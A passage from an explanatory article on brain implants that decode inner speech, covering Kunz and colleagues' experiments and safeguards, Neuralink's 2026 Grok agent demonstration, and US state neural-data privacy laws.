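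This is convincing evidence that the electrodes picked up words T12 was using only for herself. In T16, the woman who had had a stroke, the effect was weaker and appeared only after the signal to respond, and only for the first arrow.

Casey Harrell and T16 each looked at a ten-by-ten grid of coloured shapes and counted one kind, of which there were between 10 and 20. Kunz and colleagues fed the recordings to a decoder trained on imagined sentences, with a language model that could produce only the numbers from one to twenty. The language model didn't use the previous number to choose the next, so it couldn't produce a rising count merely because counts usually rise. The decoded numbers still rose by an average of 0.48 per step for Harrell and 0.33 for T16, compared with the one per step that perfect decoding would give.

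Limiting the output to numbers helped a lot. With the ordinary 125,000-word language model, the decoder found an average of two number words per trial for T16 and 0.45 for Harrell, although each trial had at least ten things to count. Someone who didn't know Harrell was counting would have seen no numbers in most of his trials.

The last experiment came closest to testing free thought. The researchers asked Harrell and T16 to think about various things for as long as they liked, then counted the words the decoder produced.

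| Prompt | Words per trial, Harrell | Words per trial, T16 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal, such as the lyrics of a song | 22.3 | 9.3 |
| Autobiographical, such as a morning routine | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| "Clear your mind" | 5.8 | 4.6 |

Most of the output was gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues chose not to publish it, partly to protect the volunteers' privacy and partly because they couldn't tell whether it matched what the volunteers had thought. They write that they could not accurately decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thinking.

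The bottom row of the table shows that the decoder produced about five words even when the volunteers were trying to think of nothing. Some may have been real stray thoughts, but a language model will also make words out of noise. A different danger, then, is that someone could read such a transcript as a record of Harrell's mind and blame him for a thought he never had.

### Training the decoder to ignore inner speech

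Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. The first is for people who use attempted speech. Engineers normally train a decoder only on attempted sentences, each labelled with its phonemes. In "imagery-silenced" training, the researchers added imagined sentences labelled as silence, so that the decoder would learn to output nothing when the user was only imagining speech.

The researchers trained the network ten times for each volunteer, from different starting points, and tested it on 30 sentences that were not used in training. Any output other than silence during an imagined sentence counted as a failure. The new training largely prevented such output, and the network decoded attempted speech about as well as before. The motor-intent dimension helped it distinguish attempted speech from imagined speech.

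The team tested this safeguard only on stored recordings. The volunteers also imagined sentences on cue, from a 50-word vocabulary, so a spontaneous thought while watching television may give the network different signals. Still, the result is encouraging, and Kunz and colleagues note that even without this training, an earlier decoder for attempted speech was good at not outputting imagined speech.

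This method would be a poor choice for anyone who wants to talk using inner speech. If Terry has drifted from attempting words towards imagining them, a decoder trained this way could gradually stop responding to him.

### Unlocking the decoder with a keyword

The second safeguard, for people who do use inner speech, keeps the decoder locked until the user silently says a keyword. The researchers chose "chittychittybangbang" because its sounds are complicated and people rarely think it.

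T12 tested the lock in real time with 40 sentences from a 50-word vocabulary. She silently said each sentence twice, once with the keyword in front and once without. The system was supposed to produce words only when she had used the keyword, and it got this right in 79 of 80 trials.

That is a good result from a short test. Even if the system stayed locked in all 40 trials without the keyword, the true rate of false openings could be as high as about 7 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/40)), at 95 per cent confidence. The rate should be lower in daily life, because the researchers set the language model to treat sentences with and without the keyword as equally likely, and a home system could treat the keyword as rare.

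After the keyword unlocked the system, it got 43.45 per cent of T12's words wrong, compared with 24 per cent in her test with the same vocabulary about a year earlier. The keyword may not have caused the higher error rate, since her signals could have changed over the year, but few people would want to talk through a system that gets more than two words in five wrong.

Both safeguards restrict the output but not the recording. To detect the keyword, the software has to decode whatever the user silently says, much as a smart speaker has to listen constantly for its name. Whoever runs the software could save those words or switch off the lock. Silence training has the same weakness. When Kunz and colleagues ran an ordinary decoder on the same recordings, its output for an imagined sentence closely resembled its output for the attempted version. These methods are promising for preventing accidental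 output, but they can't stop someone who has the recordings and a different decoder.

### The case that private thought is at risk

The worry about inner-speech decoding can be set out as an argument:

1. People do some of their private thinking in inner speech.
2. Inner speech produces activity in the speech motor cortex that differs from word to word.
3. An implant there records this activity even when the user doesn't mean to communicate.
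4. Software can turn the recording into the right words.
5. Someone else can get those words, or the recording, without the user's agreement.
6. So someone else can learn the user's private thoughts.

The first premise is true of many people, but not all. Evidence from four volunteers supports the second well, though there were large differences between them. The third follows from the hardware, because an electrode records the activity of nearby cells whatever the reason for it.

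The fourth premise is currently the weak one. Software can recover many of the words when a volunteer deliberately imagines a sentence, but when people think freely it recovers fragments and a lot of nonsense. Whether the fifth premise holds depends more on what companies, courts and thieves do than on neuroscience.

Only a weaker conclusion therefore holds today: a speech implant can pick up some words its user never meant to share. That could matter even if nobody reads them. A user who suspects that his implant is picking up his private thoughts may start to watch what he thinks, and he would lose some freedom whether or not he is right.

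### Which of today's limits could fall

For now, people are protected because a decoder for inner speech needs electrodes inside the skull, training data from the same person, that person's cooperation, and thoughts that reach the brain's speech areas.

The need for surgery is the best protection for people without implants. Nobody can use the methods of Neuralink and the universities to decode sentences by pointing a device at a stranger. Safer and cheaper operations would put more people at risk, but those people would normally know they had an implant. Headbands and earbuds that measure brain activity need no surgery, but they record from outside the skull, where the signals of millions of cells blur together.

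Speech decoders already need less training data from each user. Harrell's first decoder needed very little, and new users might have to supply even less if Neuralink trained its speech decoders on a large set of recordings, as it has done for cursor control. Users may also unintentionally supply the data needed to decode their inner speech, because a decoder trained only on attempted speech partly works on inner speech too.

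The user's cooperation is harder to do without, but it matters most during training. Once a decoder works, someone could in principle run it without asking the user. A user who knew someone was listening could still resist by thinking in pictures or silently reciting a nursery rhyme. When T12 remembered the arrows as a picture, there was less to decode in her speech area, and she still recalled every sequence correctly. But resisting all day would be exhausting, and a user who didn't know someone was listening would have no reason to try.

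The restriction to speech areas will probably loosen because some patients need decoders that use other parts of the brain. People with Broca's aphasia, a language disorder that a stroke can cause, have trouble producing words, so decoding their attempted mouth movements may not help them enough. Willett, who co-wrote the inner-speech study, told the German Ethics Council to expect implants with more electrodes, recordings from outside the motor cortex, and decoders that work with "higher-level representations" of language. A decoder that can find the word a patient is searching for is also closer to decoding what the patient means, including thoughts the patient hasn't yet put into words.

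Willett calls protecting the user's agency "a solvable engineering problem" in his slides. He is probably right about accidental output, but he seems too optimistic about the other two risks, because no decoder design can determine who may keep the recordings or what a court may demand.

### Recordings kept for later

Researchers can decode more words from a recording later than they could on the day of the session, as they already have with Pat Bennett's recordings. In The Colorado Sun (2025), Cathy Kipp, the legislator who sponsored Colorado's neural data law, asked about data collected today, "what can you read from it five years from now?"

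NIH reports that the Davis researchers plan to use the data from Harrell's nearly two years at home to improve the system. But he was speaking for only a small part of the time the system was on. If the team also stored the rest, those recordings may contain traces of whatever he heard, read or silently said to himself. In the prompted-thought experiment, Kunz and colleagues withheld the decoded words, but they report that the neural data needed to reproduce their findings are public. If those data include recordings from the thought prompts, someone with a better decoder could try again to decode the thoughts.

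Neuralink refuses to share individual data from VOICE, which frustrates outside scientists but is better for Terry's privacy. The N1 sends only a summary of each signal, but this protects him less because the summary has to contain enough information to decode speech.

Someone might also look for information other than speech. Three senators wrote in a letter to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that neural data can reveal mental health conditions and emotional states "even when anonymized", according to Fierce Biotech's *Senators call for probe into brain-computer interfaces*. It isn't clear how much of this a few patches of motor cortex could show. If Terry's signals weakened as his cells died, the recordings might more plausibly show how fast his ALS was progressing, which would interest an insurer.

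The Australian Human Rights Commission found that 24 of 30 companies that sell brain-sensing gadgets to the public could sell users' data, Darth Sahara reports. Neuralink was not among the 30, and consumer gadget companies are a poor guide to how a medical company behaves.

### "Conceptual telepathy"

Musk's ambitions go well beyond restoring speech. According to Darth Sahara, he has repeatedly predicted "conceptual telepathy", the exchange of thoughts without words. Vance describes a related idea that Silicon Valley calls the Merge, in which human and artificial intelligence become one. Neuralink gave the name Telepathy to its cursor system, which decodes intended hand movements.

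If Musk were right, a thought could be read without being put into words, and the last of today's four protections would disappear. Current speech implants, however, decode the sounds of words rather than their meanings. The parietal cells that Wandelt and colleagues recorded also seem to encode sounds.

Kunz and colleagues' conclusions give some reason to doubt Musk's prediction, though they don't discuss it. They write that decoding from the motor cortex may be limited to "concrete mental strategies" such as counting, verbal memory or recalling lyrics. A private monologue may not run in complete sentences, and it could be "difficult or impossible to decode" from that area. The Verge says that Musk is "still further away than Mars from his goal".

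Willett's forecast gives Musk some support, because a decoder for higher-level representations of language would be a step towards decoding concepts. But telepathy would also require a way to put the concept into somebody else's brain, and VOICE tests only recording. The two brains might also represent the concept differently. Decoders need training data from each person even for speech sounds. One person's idea of home involves particular rooms and people, and there is no reason to expect the same pattern of cells in another person's brain. Words avoid this problem because both people have already learned them.

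### The 72-hour visit to Kenneth Shock

Neuralink's latest work raises a more immediate question about control. In October 2026, several of its engineers stayed at a participant's home for 72 hours and built eight new features. Ifeng's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026) identifies him as Kenneth, participant P21, who has had ALS for seven years. He is evidently Kenneth Shock, who gave the March demonstration.

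Neuralink published a video of the results on 29 October. *Grok начал получать команды от мозга. Neuralink показала экспериментальный интерфейс будущего* (Antipov, 2026) describes it in detail. Automatic speech detection replaces the button. When the patient called his wife, Neuralink's phone app, Bloom, sent his synthetic voice straight into the iPhone's audio. Neuralink says the couple first got to know each other over the phone. An optional greeting can tell the person at the other end that the caller is using assistive technology.

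The "Hey Neuralink" prototype passes Shock's silent request to a Grok agent, an AI program that can operate his computer. Ifeng reports that in the demonstration, the agent took control of the screen and opened YouTube.

Removing the button is an improvement for someone with severe paralysis, because pressing it takes effort and slows down every reply. But the button was also a safeguard, because a stray thought about his guests couldn't activate it. With automatic detection, the same brain signals supply the words and determine whether anyone hears them.

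Even a very good detector could make noticeable mistakes. Suppose it checks once a second, 16 hours a day, whether Shock is trying to speak, which adds up to 57,600 checks. If it wrongly detected an attempt in one of every 10,000 checks, decoding would start about six times a day when he didn't want it to. Engineers could make the detector stricter, but then it would miss more of his attempts to speak.

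The difficulty depends on whether Shock is attempting to speak or using inner speech. Antipov describes signals linked to attempts to speak, but he also writes of saying the phrase mentally. If Shock is attempting to speak, the detector can use the shift in brain activity that separates an attempt from idle inner speech. If he is using inner speech, it has to distinguish a sentence he wants to say from one he is merely thinking, and the published research offers no equally convenient signal for that. Another new feature shows his brain activity live, so he can try different ways of saying words and see which gives the stronger signal. This might lead him towards either method.

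"Hey Neuralink" works much like the keyword that T12 tested, except that it starts the agent rather than unlocking his voice. This precaution is sensible because an agent's mistake can do more harm than a mistake in conversation. As Ifeng points out, a person using a cursor may need dozens of small steps to finish a task and watches all of them. With an agent, he gives one instruction and the software chooses the steps. At the 5.8 per cent word error rate that Neuralink announced the day before the video, about three in ten six-word commands would contain an error (1 − 0.942⁶ ≈ 0.30), if errors are independent. An error hardly matters if it makes the agent open the wrong video, but it matters a great deal if it makes the agent send an email or move money.

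The agent also involves another company's software, Grok. According to Antipov, Grok receives a decoded command rather than the brain recording, which is much better for privacy. Shock's requests could still reveal a lot about him, as anyone's search history does.

The new features probably give Shock more control over his life overall, but a little less over each sentence. He could regain most of that lost control if he had an off switch that didn't depend on the speech decoder, such as one he controls with his eyes, and if the agent showed him his command before doing anything he couldn't undo. It is unclear from the available accounts whether he has either.

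### What the law protects

Five US states have passed laws on neural data, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*. Delaware's legislature had also passed a neural data bill, but the governor had not signed it when the article appeared.

| State | Date | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Passed in 2024 | Treats neural data as sensitive, but only if a company uses them to identify people |
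| California | In force since January 2025 | Lets consumers limit how a business uses their neural data |
| Montana | In force since October 2025 | Gives neural data protections like those for genetic data |
| Connecticut | Mostly in force since July 2026 | Requires consent before a company processes neural data |
| Vermont | Approved in May 2026 | Recognises rights to mental privacy and freedom of thought |

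The effective dates of the California, Montana and Connecticut laws come from *Emerging U.S. Regulation of Neural Data*, a blog post by the software vendor Captain Compliance.

These laws mostly extend consumer privacy rules, and they protect people who buy and use devices, as Collins told Vermont's legislators in *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026). California's law can help protect against later analysis. It lets consumers restrict a business to uses reasonably necessary for the product or service they asked for, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026).

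Colorado's definition covers only data used for identification, while Connecticut's is broader (Arnold & Porter, 2025). Neuralink records Terry to decode his words, not to identify him, so Colorado's law might not apply to his recordings even if he lived in Colorado.

The patient almost certainly doesn't live in any of the five states, because none is within a few hours' drive of the trial hospital in Dallas. Moving to California wouldn't help him much, because the state's consumer privacy law exempts data from clinical trials that follow federal rules on research with people. Colorado and Connecticut have similar exemptions.

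Vermont's law, *H.814* (2026), recognises the rights of "each individual", not only of consumers. The original bill would also have let individuals sue and required companies to delete neural data when a person withdrew consent, according to a survey of state bills by the law firm Cooley (2026). *Data Privacy, Technology and AI*, by the law firm Downs Rachlin Martin, describes the final version as a statement of rights, which may be harder to enforce.

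Some of the other bills in Cooley's survey address the risks more directly. One in Illinois would make companies disclose whether a device collects more data than it needs for its advertised purpose. It exempts licensed health-care providers who use a device for medical purposes, so it might not bind the hospital in a trial like VOICE. Another bill would generally stop health insurers from using neural data in their decisions, and stop employers from demanding it. A California bill would ban workplace surveillance tools that collect neural data.

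HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law in the US, covers neural data collected in medical contexts, according to Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws*. It should therefore bind the Dallas hospital. But HIPAA usually doesn't cover a company that sponsors a trial, and participants normally authorise the hospital to send the company their data.

Congress has not passed a law specifically on neural data. The U.S. Senate's *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025* (2025), or MIND Act, would tell the FTC to study how to govern such data. The bill would cover implants as well as wearable devices, according to Cooley's *The MIND Act* (2025), so the study could look at companies like Neuralink. But the study alone would give Terry no new rights, and Modern Action's *MIND Act of 2025* lists the bill as still in committee with no vote scheduled.

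UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025, asking governments to protect mental privacy. The recommendation covers medicine and research, so its principles apply to people in trials. But it isn't binding, and the United States had already announced it would leave UNESCO.

Chile went further in 2021, when it amended its constitution to require special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator through a consumer headset. The company had kept the data for research, and the court held that this required his express consent. That reasoning should also protect people in Chilean trials, but it has no legal force in Texas.

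For now, Terry's main legal protections are probably the federal rules on research with human subjects and the consent form he signed. The form should state who can keep his recordings, for how long, and whether Neuralink may use them to train other products. If it is vague on those points, the neural data laws described here are unlikely to provide the missing protection.
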